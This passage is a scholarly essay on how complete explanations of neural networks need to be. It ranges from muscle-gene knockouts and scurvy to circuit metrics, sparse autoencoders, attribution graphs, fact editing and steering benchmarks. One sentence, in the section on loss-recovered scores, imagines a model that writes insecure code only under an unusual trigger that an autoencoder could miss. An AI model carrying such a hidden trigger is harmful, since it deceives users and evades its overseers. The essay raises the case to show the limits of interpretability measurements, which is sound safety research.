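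The argument is strongest when an omitted factor makes an intervention fail completely. In 1992, for example, Michael Rudnicki, Rudolf Jaenisch and colleagues bred mice without MyoD, a gene that helps turn embryonic cells into muscle. The mice developed apparently normal muscle. A related gene, Myf5, had become more active and seemed to be compensating for the loss. The following year the team bred mice that lacked both genes, and these formed no skeletal muscle.

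We can write the simplest version of this explanation as a rule, where 1 means that a gene is working or that muscle forms, and 0 means the opposite:

muscle = the larger of MyoD and Myf5

While Myf5 is 1, changing MyoD from 1 to 0 leaves the result at 1. A biologist who knew only about MyoD would have a true explanation of how muscle normally forms but would be wrong about how to prevent it. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers in GPT-2 small, the backup heads had a similar effect.

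Even the two-gene rule was incomplete. Myf5 lies next to a third gene, Mrf4, and the alteration that disabled Myf5 had also disturbed Mrf4. In 2004 Lina Kassar-Duchossoy, Shahragim Tajbakhsh and colleagues disabled MyoD and Myf5 while leaving Mrf4 intact, and the mice still formed some skeletal muscle. The original double knockout had prevented muscle from forming partly because it affected a gene that was not in the explanation. Nobody could have predicted from the two listed genes that a more precise intervention on them would fail to prevent all skeletal muscle from forming.

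A list of genes would not have been enough either. One also has to know that the genes can replace one another, because the right intervention would be different if each added a little muscle. *From interventions to mechanistic explanations* (Baetu, 2016) argues more generally that ideal interventions can establish a web of causal dependencies but reveal little about how the factors are organised. So if control is the reason for wanting completeness, the explanation has to cover how the parts are organised as well as what they are.

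### Remedies that came before explanations

Medicine seems to offer plenty of control without explanation. Doctors could relieve headaches with aspirin from 1899, when it went on sale, but they did not know how it worked until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. If control is this easily available without explanations, it is hard to see why anyone should value explanations for providing it.

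One reply is that the doctors did have an explanation. Siegel and Craver distinguish *etiological* explanations, which cite earlier causes of an event, from *constitutive* ones, which describe the mechanism at work within a system. "The headache stopped because she took aspirin" is a good etiological explanation. This reply saves premise 1, but it hardly helps the case for completeness, because it means that an explanation with very little detail gave doctors a great deal of control.

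A better reply is that control without understanding is fragile, as the history of scurvy shows. The British navy largely eliminated the disease by giving sailors lemon juice, long before anyone had identified vitamin C. Sailors could know that acidic fruit prevented scurvy, but that rule worked only while the fruit stayed the same. In the 1860s the navy switched to limes from the West Indies. Their juice was a poor remedy because it contained much less of the vitamin, but nobody knew about the difference or what to test for.

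But the navy lacked only one fact, the identity of the active ingredient. Someone who knew it could have rejected the limes without knowing that the body needs vitamin C to make sound collagen, the protein that holds its tissues together. The episode strongly supports finding the right cause, as Ross recommends, but it gives much less support for going on to find every other relevant factor.

Control can also come from facts that are not about mechanisms. Elber-Dorozko discusses the puzzle of whether anyone could walk through the city of Königsberg and cross every bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved that such a walk requires either none or exactly two of the city's land areas to have an odd number of bridges. Königsberg had four such areas, so the walk was impossible. Demolishing any one bridge would have left only two, making the walk possible. Elber-Dorozko argues that mathematical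 relations like this one can explain because they allow manipulation, even though they are neither causal nor mechanistic.

A mechanist may answer that mechanistic explanations already include the layout of the bridges, since layout is a kind of organisation. But the layout doesn't include the theorem, and without the theorem the city council would not know that removing any single bridge would make the walk possible. If explanations are valuable because they give control, this kind of knowledge deserves as much credit as another detail about the mechanism.

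### Explaining what nobody can change

The opposite objection is that we can explain things without controlling them. When the core of a star much heavier than the Sun can no longer release energy by nuclear fusion, it collapses under its own gravity, and the star's outer layers usually explode into space. Astronomers can explain this well but cannot prevent it.

Woodward anticipated such cases. For him, an explanatory relationship is one that people could use for control *in principle*, and Woodward (2000) clarifies that it must correctly describe what would happen if someone carried out the manipulation. Ross similarly argues that we cannot move the moon, but we have information about what would happen to the tides if we could. Likewise, astronomers can say that the star would have ended as a white dwarf, a small dense remnant, if it had been as light as the Sun.

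This is a good defence of interventionism as a theory of explanation, but it doesn't defend the argument from control. Premise 1 is attractive because people have obvious reasons to want to cure diseases or prevent accidents. Those reasons don't apply to information about an intervention that will never take place, so if that information is valuable, its value must come from somewhere else. Elber-Dorozko limits her proposal to the cognitive sciences partly because she suspects that researchers in fields such as fundamental physics may care less about manipulating what they study.

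The objection is weakest where interventions are easy. Anyone with full access to a neural network can change any of its weights or activations, so interventions that would be hypothetical for a star are routine for a network. Researchers still have to test whether a change produces the behaviour they wanted.

### Control for what purpose?

How much people need to know to control something depends on what they want to bring about or prevent. For example, in 1987, several years before the knockout experiments, Robert Davis, Harold Weintraub and Andrew Lassar turned mouse fibroblasts, which are connective tissue cells, into muscle cells by switching on MyoD. Knowing about this one gene was enough to make muscle, but not to prevent it from forming in an embryo, where other genes could take over.

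The same holds whenever several routes lead to one outcome. We need only one reliable route to produce the outcome, but to prevent it we have to block every route or a step they all share. The argument from control therefore supports completeness much more strongly when the aim is prevention. Even then, we need a complete list of the routes rather than a complete account of each, because cutting a route at one point is enough to block it.

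Craver argues that this does not make explanation subjective. Purposes and context determine which question we are asking and how much detail will satisfy us, but whether a fact is relevant to that question is as objective as anything else. Ross agrees that standards of explanation should not vary with the audience, since whether a virus causes measles does not depend on who hears the explanation.

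Both are right that wanting a factor to be relevant does not make it relevant. But purposes enter Ross's own account well before anyone communicates an explanation. A cause counts as fast enough relative to a timescale and stable relative to a range of background conditions, and inquirers choose that timescale and range with some use in mind. For example, vitamin C prevents scurvy anywhere on Earth, and Ross sensibly ignores wildly different environments because nobody needs the remedy to work in them.

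So the argument establishes a narrower form of completeness than the mechanists' norm. Given a purpose, an explanation should include every factor that could make the planned intervention fail under the conditions in which people will rely on it. Whether it does is an objective matter, but an explanation that is complete for one purpose may be dangerously incomplete for another. Choosing the purpose involves value judgments that facts about the mechanism cannot settle.

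### Understanding for its own sake

Completeness may matter for a reason other than control. People also want to understand the world out of what the philosopher Carl Hempel, quoted by Ross, called "sheer intellectual curiosity". Curiosity fits the case of the dying star better than intervention does. If understanding is good in itself, a relevant detail might be worth having even if nobody could ever use it.

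Whether this supports completeness depends on what "understanding" means. If it means a person's grasp of how something works, a more complete explanation can reduce it. Craver calls an ideally complete description "utterly unilluminating to human beings". A student will understand how a nerve fires better from a good diagram than from an inventory of every relevant ion channel.

Understanding might instead be the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. On that view, knowing any relevant factor adds to understanding, because it lets us answer at least one more question. But control in principle amounts to the same ability, and Craver himself treats the ability to control a system as a mark of understanding it. Understanding and control are then reasons to collect the same knowledge, and the two justifications differ only on whether its value lies in its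 use.

Curiosity can therefore justify completeness as a long-term ideal for a science, including a science of neural networks, but it is a much less convincing reason to require completeness of each explanation. Once researchers know the main causes of one phenomenon, they may well learn more about the world by studying another than by tracking down the last weak influence on the first. A regulator also needs a better reason than curiosity to make a company pay for a complete explanation.

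## How is the completeness of an explanation measured in a neural network?

Researchers have to use experiments to infer what an explanation leaves out, because nobody has a complete list of everything relevant to a network's behaviour. Some damage a circuit and the whole model in the same way and compare the results. Others measure how much of the model's performance an explanation can reproduce, or test its claims about what each part does. These methods catch different omissions, so an explanation can do well on one and fail another.

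### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed the best-known criteria in 2022, along with their circuit for indirect object identification. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F a score for how well either performs the task. For F, they used the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. To score the circuit, they ablated every attention head outside it. C∖K is the circuit with a set of parts K removed.

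- *Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- *Completeness* requires the two to stay alike when they lose the same parts, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C.
- *Minimality* requires every part to matter. For each part in C, there should be some set of other parts whose removal leaves the circuit in a state where losing this part as well changes F noticeably.

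A toy case shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and each can do the task alone. F is 1 if the task gets done and 0 otherwise. A researcher proposes a circuit that contains only A.

With nothing removed: F(M) = 1 and F(C) = 1, a difference of 0

With A removed from both: F(M∖A) = 1 and F(C∖A) = 0, a difference of 1

The circuit is perfectly faithful but badly incomplete. Adding B makes it complete, because a circuit with both heads behaves like the model whichever head we remove. Both heads also pass the minimality test. Removing B from the intact circuit changes nothing, but removing it after A stops the circuit from performing the task, which is why the criterion allows other parts to be removed first.

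Together, completeness and minimality come close to Craver and Kaplan's norm of including "all and only" the relevant factors. Both are needed because the entire network is trivially faithful and complete, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) notes, drawing on earlier work. But the two criteria apply only to the list of parts. Craver and Kaplan's norm also covers what the parts do and how they are organised, and F does not depend on any account of either.

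### How the indirect-object circuit scored

The whole of GPT-2 small scored 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, so it reproduced 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness was harder to test because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to try. Wang and colleagues instead chose subsets K in three ways. They picked heads at random, they removed whole classes of heads such as all the name movers, and they ran a greedy search that built K one head at a time. At each step, the search drew a few heads at random and added the one that most widened the gap between the circuit and the model.

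Random sets and whole classes produced only small gaps. The greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the intact model's score of 3.56. The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence. A model that could not tell the two names apart would score zero. One of the damaging sets combined two name movers with three heads from the second route for detecting a repeated name. Because the sets mixed classes like this, Wang and colleagues could not work out from them what the circuit was missing.

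The criterion requires a small gap for *every* subset, so the circuit fails it. How much this matters depends on which components a researcher wants to remove. The small gaps offer some reassurance to a researcher who plans to switch off one class of heads, but not to someone who needs to know how the model behaves when arbitrary components are removed.

The reduced circuit lacked the backup heads and the two *negative name movers*, which work against the right answer. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but removing components at random or class by class easily showed that it was incomplete. Under the greedy search, the most demanding version of the completeness test, both circuits had similarly large gaps, so that version could not distinguish the better explanation from the worse one.

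Every head passed the minimality test, some narrowly. For two of the backup heads, the researchers' best evidence was a drop in score from 0.45 to 0.41, measured after the name movers and negative heads had been removed. That drop is about 1% of the full model's score. The philosophers' norm sets no minimum size for a relevant factor, but researchers working with noisy measurements have to set one, and a lower threshold would presumably have let more heads in.

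### Later tests of completeness

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces most incompleteness to OR gates, in which either input is enough, as with heads A and B. The paper contrasts these with AND gates, which need all their inputs, and adders, in which each input contributes separately.

Most automatic methods for finding circuits run the model on a normal input, disturb one connection at a time, and keep the connections that change the output when disturbed. This works for AND gates and adders, but not for OR gates, in which either of two heads, A and B, can do the task alone. Disturbing A changes nothing because B still does the task. If the search then deletes A, it will find that B matters and keep it, so the circuit includes only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the order of the search. Faster methods that estimate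 every connection's effect at once, without deleting any, tend to miss both heads.

Chen and colleagues add the reverse experiment. They run the model on an altered input that calls for a different answer, then restore one connection at a time to its normal activity. Restoring either A or B brings the behaviour back, so the reverse experiment finds both. It misses parts that work only together, because restoring one alone has no effect, but the ordinary experiment finds those. Chen and colleagues combined the two experiments and tested the combined method on GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification and two other tasks. Removing the combined method's circuits damaged performance more than removing ordinary circuits with the same number of connections. The two kinds of circuit reproduced the behaviour about equally well, which Chen and colleagues concede makes their circuits' advantage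 hard to demonstrate directly.

They also change the measure. Because nobody can sample enough subsets, they follow earlier researchers in removing the whole circuit from the model once and measuring how far performance falls. This takes much less computation, and it identifies the circuit containing only A as incomplete, because removing A doesn't reduce performance. But a circuit can pass this test when it would fail Wang and colleagues', as we can see by building more toy models.

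| What the model needs | Proposed circuit | Does the circuit alone do the task? | Does removing it stop the task? | Removal that exposes the omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | Yes | No | A |
| P and Q | P | No | Yes | None needed |
| P, and either A or B | P and A | Yes | Yes | A |

In the second row, removing P stops the model from doing the task, so a circuit that leaves out half of what the model needs gets a full score on the removal test. Checking faithfulness as well would catch that mistake. The last row is more troubling. The circuit of P and A is sufficient, because it does the task alone, and necessary, because the model fails without it, but it leaves out B. Only removing A by itself from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission. Chen and colleagues analyze only gates that feed directly into the output, so their analysis does not cover this case.

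GPT-2 small seems to have roughly this arrangement, with the S-inhibition heads as P, the name movers as A and the backups as B. It is therefore quite realistic that a necessary and sufficient circuit could still lack something an intervention would activate.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested published circuits against a similar set of requirements. Ideally, a circuit should match the model's performance, removing it should eliminate the ability, and it should contain no redundant connections. The circuit for continuing a repeated sequence passed two of the three tests, and a circuit for completing the documentation of Python code passed the redundancy test. The redundancy requirement needs careful wording, though, because a backup looks redundant until the part it replaces fails.

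Miller and colleagues re-examined the 87% figure for indirect object identification, which is an average. When they scored each sentence separately, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. A few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the denominator, the model's own gap between the names, was close to zero. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. They also found that other reasonable ways of ablating would have put the score above 100% or below zero. The spread across sentences is a serious problem under the philosophers' norm, because a circuit that overshoots on one sentence and undershoots on another has left out something that makes a difference to both, and this omission doesn't show in the average.

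### Coverage, and what a score of 90% can hide

Circuits made of attention heads are too coarse for many purposes, and researchers who prefer to work with features usually get them from a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The rewritten vector is never quite the same as the original. To see how much the difference matters, researchers put the rewritten vector back into the model and measure the model's loss, which is its average penalty for failing to predict the next token. They then compare three losses:

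loss recovered = (loss with activations ablated − loss with activations rewritten) ÷ (loss with activations ablated − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, ablating the activations raises it to 8.0, and the rewritten activations give 3.5. Then

loss recovered = (8.0 − 3.5) ÷ (8.0 − 3.0) = 4.5 ÷ 5.0 = 90%

The 90% score makes the explanation sound more complete than it is, largely because the score comes from comparison with a model that has lost an entire set of activations. If a gentler ablation had raised the loss only to 5.0, the same autoencoder would have scored 75%. The remaining 0.5 increase in loss is also substantial. Measured in nats, the usual unit, it lowers the model's typical probability for the correct token by about 39%.

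An average over ordinary text also barely reflects rare behaviour. If the model does something important on one token in 10,000, and the autoencoder misses it so badly that the loss on those tokens rises by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.001 and the score drops from 90% to 89.98%. An autoencoder could easily score well while missing the behaviour of a model that writes insecure code only under an unusual trigger.

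Even recovering 100% of the loss would not amount to an explanation, because a device that copied the activations exactly would do the same without identifying any meaningful features. Like the simulations that Baetu recommends, a high score shows that the listed items can reproduce the network's performance, but it does not show whether anyone has described them correctly.

Coverage scores for circuits can also exceed 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit for one type of ambiguous sentence, meaning that the circuit's logit gap was about three and a half times the whole model's. This can happen when a circuit leaves out parts that work against the answer. When the researchers lowered the threshold for including features, the scores moved towards 1, but slowly and unevenly.

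On the philosophers' account, adding a relevant factor always makes an explanation more complete, but it can raise or lower a coverage score. The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small are another example. According to Wang and colleagues' figures, removing them from the circuit raises its score from 3.10 to 4.07, or 114% of the model's. The circuit scores 0.46 below the model with these heads and 0.51 above it without them, so the measure of faithfulness barely changes even though the heads clearly affect the outcome.

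### Attribution graphs

In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a method for explaining one response at a time. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the MLPs compute instead of reconstructing a single vector. They then replace the MLPs with it and trace how features influence one another on a particular prompt. This produces an *attribution graph*, a network of arrows from the words of the prompt through the features to the predicted token.

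Because the imitation is imperfect, the graph also contains *error nodes*, which stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Two scores measure how much the graph depends on the error nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that one can trace back to the prompt through features alone. The *completeness score* is the share of influence entering each node that comes from features or words rather than errors, averaged across nodes with more weight on those that matter more to the output.

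In a very small example graph, the output receives 80% of its influence from one feature and 20% from an error node. That feature receives half its influence from the prompt and half from another error node.

replacement score = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

completeness score = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.8) = about 67%

In the second line, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.8, which is its share of the influence on the output. The completeness score is higher because it counts the explained part of the last step even when earlier steps are not fully explained. An auditor should ask for both scores, since a graph may explain the last step before the answer well but the earlier steps poorly.

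These scores have an advantage over loss recovered because they record the unexplained part on the graph itself, where it enters. But they cover only what the graph is meant to explain. As Barez and colleagues note, the method fixes the attention patterns at their values on the original prompt. The graph can show that information about "Mary" reached the final position, but not why the heads attended to Mary rather than John. In the circuit for indirect object identification, that is most of what needs explaining, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph for that sentence could score 100% on completeness and leave the central step unexplained.

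### Testing claims about what the parts do

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests an explanation of what each part of a network does. The explanation implies that certain differences between inputs do not matter to a given part. If it is right, replacing that part's activations with those from another input that differs only in those respects should preserve the behaviour. The researchers make such replacements throughout the network and measure how much of the performance remains.

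Wang and colleagues ran smaller experiments on the same principle. They suspected that the heads which detect a repeated name pass on its position in the sentence rather than the name itself. To test this, they replaced these heads' output with output from sentences where a different name was repeated in the same position. The replacement had less than 8% of the effect of disturbing the S-inhibition heads that receive the signal. When they used output from sentences where the position changed, the effect was at least 88% as large. These results support a claim about what information the heads pass on, which ablation alone could not do.

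Causal scrubbing comes closer to the philosophers' norm than a list of parts does, because it also tests what the parts do. But an explanation that treats every difference between inputs as important passes automatically, because it permits no real replacements. Researchers therefore have to weigh the result against how much the explanation simplifies. The full method also follows each path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which Miller and colleagues say often makes the method impractical.

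*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proposed a stricter measure. It used explanations of small transformers, trained to pick the largest number in a list, to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Running a model on every possible input also proves its accuracy, but that takes a very long computation and requires no understanding of the model. A good explanation shortens the proof by showing which cases can be treated alike. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

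A proof covers all inputs, including the rare ones that an average conceals, so every omission that could lower accuracy weakens the guarantee. But a proof does not show whether the explanation includes all the relevant parts, and someone who wanted a looser guarantee could stop early. Gross and colleagues also found that small unexplained errors accumulate from step to step, which is a considerable obstacle for larger models.

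### Five dimensions of evaluation

Researchers use so many different measures that they often can't compare the scores of two explanations of the same behaviour. To address this, Barez and colleagues propose a framework of five dimensions and recommend that researchers report results on all of them, including unfavourable ones.

| Dimension | What it asks | An example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
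| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the parts' real effects? | Correlation between each part's assigned importance and the effect of ablating it |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Loss recovered |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between repeated runs of the method |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Performance lost when the parts are ablated |
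| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

Barez and colleagues use completeness to mean coverage. They also suggest measuring it by how much of the variation in the activations remains unexplained, and by *behavioural coverage*, the share of prompts on which ablating the identified parts has at least a minimum effect. Behavioural coverage depends heavily on the minimum chosen. If a head shifted the gap between the names by 0.2 on every prompt and the minimum was 0.1, behavioural coverage would be 100%, although the head accounted for less than 6% of the average gap.

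This framework also uses "faithfulness" differently from Wang and colleagues. Their 87% faithfulness figure would count here as a *sufficiency score*, which belongs to causal validity, while "attribution faithfulness" refers to the accuracy of importance scores. High faithfulness in two reports could therefore refer to different measurements.

The framework has no direct counterpart to the test that removes the same parts from the circuit and the model. In the toy model that needs P and either A or B, a proposed circuit of P and A scores 100% on sufficiency, necessity and behavioural coverage, even though it omits B. Stability might reveal B indirectly. A search that had to choose between A and B could return P and A on one run and P and B on another, which would suggest that the model has two ways of doing the same thing. Chen and colleagues found something like this when they compared 30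 circuits from different random starting points. Circuits from the ordinary methods varied more from run to run than those from the combined method, which is designed to include both alternatives.

Human interpretability may even conflict with the philosophers' norm, since adding relevant detail can make an explanation harder to understand and so lower its score on this dimension. Barez and colleagues do not claim that the five dimensions combine into a single verdict. They expect a strong method to do well on all five, but admit that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis and that studies with human participants are expensive.

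They also report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. The circuit for indirect object identification did well by that standard, and its remaining gaps are probably not unusual.

### Is locating a component the same as explaining it?

None of the scores for circuits test whether an explanation correctly describes what each component does, and better coverage would not fix this. If the labels "name movers" and "S-inhibition heads" were swapped in the account of GPT-2 small, the explanation would be badly wrong, but its scores for faithfulness, completeness and minimality would not change, because F depends only on which heads the circuit contains.

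Several philosophers and researchers have argued more generally that finding where something happens in a network is not enough to explain it. Martina Vilas and colleagues argued in 2024 that research on the inner workings of AI could learn from cognitive neuroscience, where researchers have long disputed how much they learn from finding where in the brain a function takes place. In the same year, Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook criticised explaining AI systems piece by piece because it does not reveal how the whole system works. They proposed a more ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability that would coordinate different methods, as biologists do, to discover how a system is organised.

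Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, divide the problem into steps. An intervention can show that a component is causally relevant. Researchers need further experiments to establish what role the component plays, and still more to establish how the roles depend on one another. An ablation may not measure the component's own contribution, because the rest of the system responds to the damage. For example, when researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The immediate effect came from disturbing other circuits that the region sends signals to.

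Their example of organisation comes from mice that had to remember a planned movement briefly before making it. Activity in both sides of the brain during this delay predicted the movement. When experimenters silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but recovered quickly once the silencing stopped. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Hu and colleagues infer that each side can hold the plan alone and that a connection between them lets one restore the other. A list containing "left side" and "right side" would name every part at that level but leave out the connection that explains the recovery.

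The charge is fair to the scores but less fair to the best explanations. Wang and colleagues did investigate what their heads do, and not only through the experiments on the repeated name's position. They also altered the signals that the S-inhibition heads send, reversing the information about the position of the subject, the information about its name, or both. The resulting gap between the logits of the two names was close to

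2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and the name variable is 0 when the name is an unrelated one. The average error was only 7% of the normal gap. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". This is a claim about a role, with a size attached, and it could have turned out false.

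Other parts of the account say only where a step happens. Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". By the philosophers' norm, that gap is as real as a missing head would be. But it doesn't lower any of the circuit's scores, because the heads attend to the right word whether or not anyone knows why.

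## Do fuller explanations of neural networks give more control over them?

If the argument from control is right, adding relevant factors to a true explanation of a network's behaviour should help people change or prevent that behaviour. Neural networks are an unusually good place to test this because they are so easy to intervene on.

An ideal experiment would give people explanations of the same behaviour that differed only in completeness, then compare how well they controlled it. Most published experiments test something easier. In some, researchers can explain part of what a network does but still don't know how to change it. In others, they can control a network without explaining it. An explanation may therefore be neither sufficient nor necessary for control, but these results don't settle whether control improves as an explanation becomes more complete. There is much less evidence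 on that question.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced *causal tracing*, a method for locating facts in a language model, and used it to choose which layers to edit to change a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the location of a fact predicts the best place to edit it. The test used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that the model could complete correctly.

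Causal tracing compares three runs of the model. Suppose the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. The researchers save the activations from this run. They then add random noise to the words "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.1%. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore the saved outputs of a few neighbouring layers. If the probability rose to 46%, those layers would score about 50%, because restoring them recovered about half of the probability that the noise removed.

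Hase and colleagues edited each fact with ROME, a method from Meng's team that changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They repeated the edit at nine different layers and scored each attempt:

rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) ÷ (1 − old probability)

An edit that raised the false answer from 2% to 99% would score 0.97 ÷ 0.98, or 99%.

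Edits worked no better at layers with strong tracing effects, although they should have if the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. At layer 6, the usual place to apply ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

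Those two percentages overstate the case. ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The follow-up experiments are more persuasive. Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning (further training) selected layers, and erasing or strengthening facts as well as replacing them. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, although much of the variation remained unexplained.

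Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where an intervention can change the model's output. These locations can differ because each layer adds to a running total, so an edit at one layer may override what several others contributed.

This is a clear case where a true finding about a mechanism was no guide to where to intervene. But a tracing score only identifies a location. Any mechanist would also want the explanation to cover what the layers do with the information, so the study provides little evidence about what a fuller explanation would have achieved. It also covered only short factual prompts and two models that are now old and small.

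### Removing a fact for good

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used a fuller explanation of how a model recalls facts. Earlier research suggested that some MLP layers look up facts about an athlete and add them to the vector at the athlete's name, and that later components extract the athlete's sport and turn it into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing measure only effects on the output, so Guo and colleagues expected them to favour the extraction stage. An edit there could stop the model from stating a fact but leave the fact stored in the model, and a different prompt might still elicit it.

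They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one task they replaced athletes' sports with wrong ones, and in another they changed the answer for everyone in a sport, for example by making the model output "golf" for every basketball player. They fine-tuned either the lookup layers or the components that output tracing had selected, keeping the number of trainable weights equal. For comparison, they also fine-tuned randomly chosen components and the whole model.

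Then they tried to recover the old facts by asking about them in a multiple-choice format, and by retraining each model on the true answers for half of the edited facts to see whether the other half came back. Edits to the lookup layers held up best in both tests and had fewer unintended effects on the model's other abilities. Edits guided by output tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' result.

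Of the studies discussed here, this one best supports the argument from control. Because the researchers knew what each stage did, they could tell where an edit would last and where it would only hide the fact. But the experiment compared two kinds of explanation rather than two degrees of completeness, because the lookup account selects different components instead of adding factors to the output-tracing account. The lookup account, though better, was also far from complete. For the athletes, the researchers chose the layers where a probe's accuracy at predicting the sport rose quickly, but they did not work out how those layers perform the lookup.

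Suppressing a model's answer on one prompt takes far less knowledge than getting it to give a specific new one. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes attempts to make a model drop one answer and give another by changing features on an attribution graph. Changing random features removed the original answer about as often as changing features chosen for their labels, but the labelled features produced the new answer much more often. On one set of prompts about products, they succeeded 41.7% of the time, compared with 7.6% for random features.

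Random damage stops one answer on one occasion, but it isn't reliable prevention, since the model may still give the answer when someone rephrases the question. It is therefore consistent with the idea that prevention needs a more complete explanation than production does.

Another experiment compares an intervention on a known mechanism with one that bypasses it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied a model that updates an internal state step by step, and identified the part of its activations that holds the state. Editing that part directly produced the intended next state about 80% of the time. Adding a general-purpose vector to the activations produced it in 64.3% of new cases, but changed the activations more than twice as much, mostly outside the part that holds the state. So people could control the model fairly well without using the mechanism,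 but using it gave them somewhat better and more precise control.

It is still hard to predict when such knowledge will help. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) located the computations behind AI agents' failures by using records of people stepping in to correct the agents. Editing those computations sometimes worked better than training the model to imitate the corrections, but no quick measurement predicted when. Which method worked better could differ even between copies of one model trained from different random starting points.

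### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Most of the evidence about control comes from *steering*, which means changing a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector that represents a concept. If a feature from a sparse autoencoder represents the Golden Gate Bridge, strengthening it should make the model write about the bridge. Prompting the model to write about the bridge could have the same effect.

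*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of 500 concepts, it tried to make the model include the concept in its responses to ten ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one of them lowered it sharply. The paper separately measured how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

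| Method | What it does | Steering (out of 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small change to the activations | 0.741 | Not tested |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
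| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the feature whose label matches the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | Uses the direction that best detects the concept | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered the models best, though it requires no knowledge of their internals, and its lead was larger on the bigger model. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for steering, so knowing how a model represents a concept was not enough to make the model use it.

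Later work has weakened the result for sparse autoencoders but not reversed it. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that many features had poor labels, so they matched features to the tags that users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. Steering the 9-billion-parameter model with these features scored close to LoRA but below prompting. They note that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, and they describe feature steering as "controlled damage".

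*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on more practical tasks with three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. One task required responses in a given form, such as all lower case or a single sentence. Prompting succeeded 90–96% of the time, compared with 28–39% for the best steering method for each model. No steering method made a model end with the exact words "Hope this helps!" The comparison favors prompting, because the prompted model received the instruction and the steered model received only the question, but it does show that steering along one direction can convey only a little of an instruction.

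Steering did better on some other tasks. When models had to use software tools over several turns of conversation, the best steering method beat prompting on all three models, though the highest success rate was only 10.5%. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, steering raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 81.4% to as much as 84.3%, while prompting lowered it to 79.3%. Accuracy rose more on a competition exam, from 10% to 26.7%, but this is probably a gain of five problems out of 30. Cai and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so only *AxBench* compares all three approaches.

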